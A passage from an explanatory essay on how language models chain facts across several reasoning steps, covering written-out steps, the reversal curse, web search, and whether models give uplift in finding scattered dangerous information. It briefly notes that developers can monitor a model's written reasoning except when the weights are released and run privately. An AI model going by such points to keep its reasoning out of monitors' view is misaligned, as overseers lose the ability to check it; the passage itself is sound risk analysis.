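But this limit applies only when a model has to answer immediately. A model that can write out its steps can split a three-hop question into three one-hop questions, as the models that Balesni and colleagues trained did with two-hop questions about invented families. If a model gets each fact right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three steps right about 86% of the time (0.95³).

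A model that can search the web doesn't need all the facts in its weights. Once it finds a page with the missing fact, it can use that fact just as a filtered model can use the abstract in its prompt.

Writing out steps doesn't let a model reach every conclusion. The reversal curse can stop it from retrieving the next name, as Hu and colleagues found with birth years. The model also has to recognize which facts are worth combining, and this may be harder than combining them when no question points to those facts. Developers can also monitor the written steps, unless they have released the weights and other people can run the model privately.

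O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is reassuring when a single page contains the information, but less so when the information is scattered over many pages, because a model could then save the person the work of finding the right pages and seeing how the pieces fit together.
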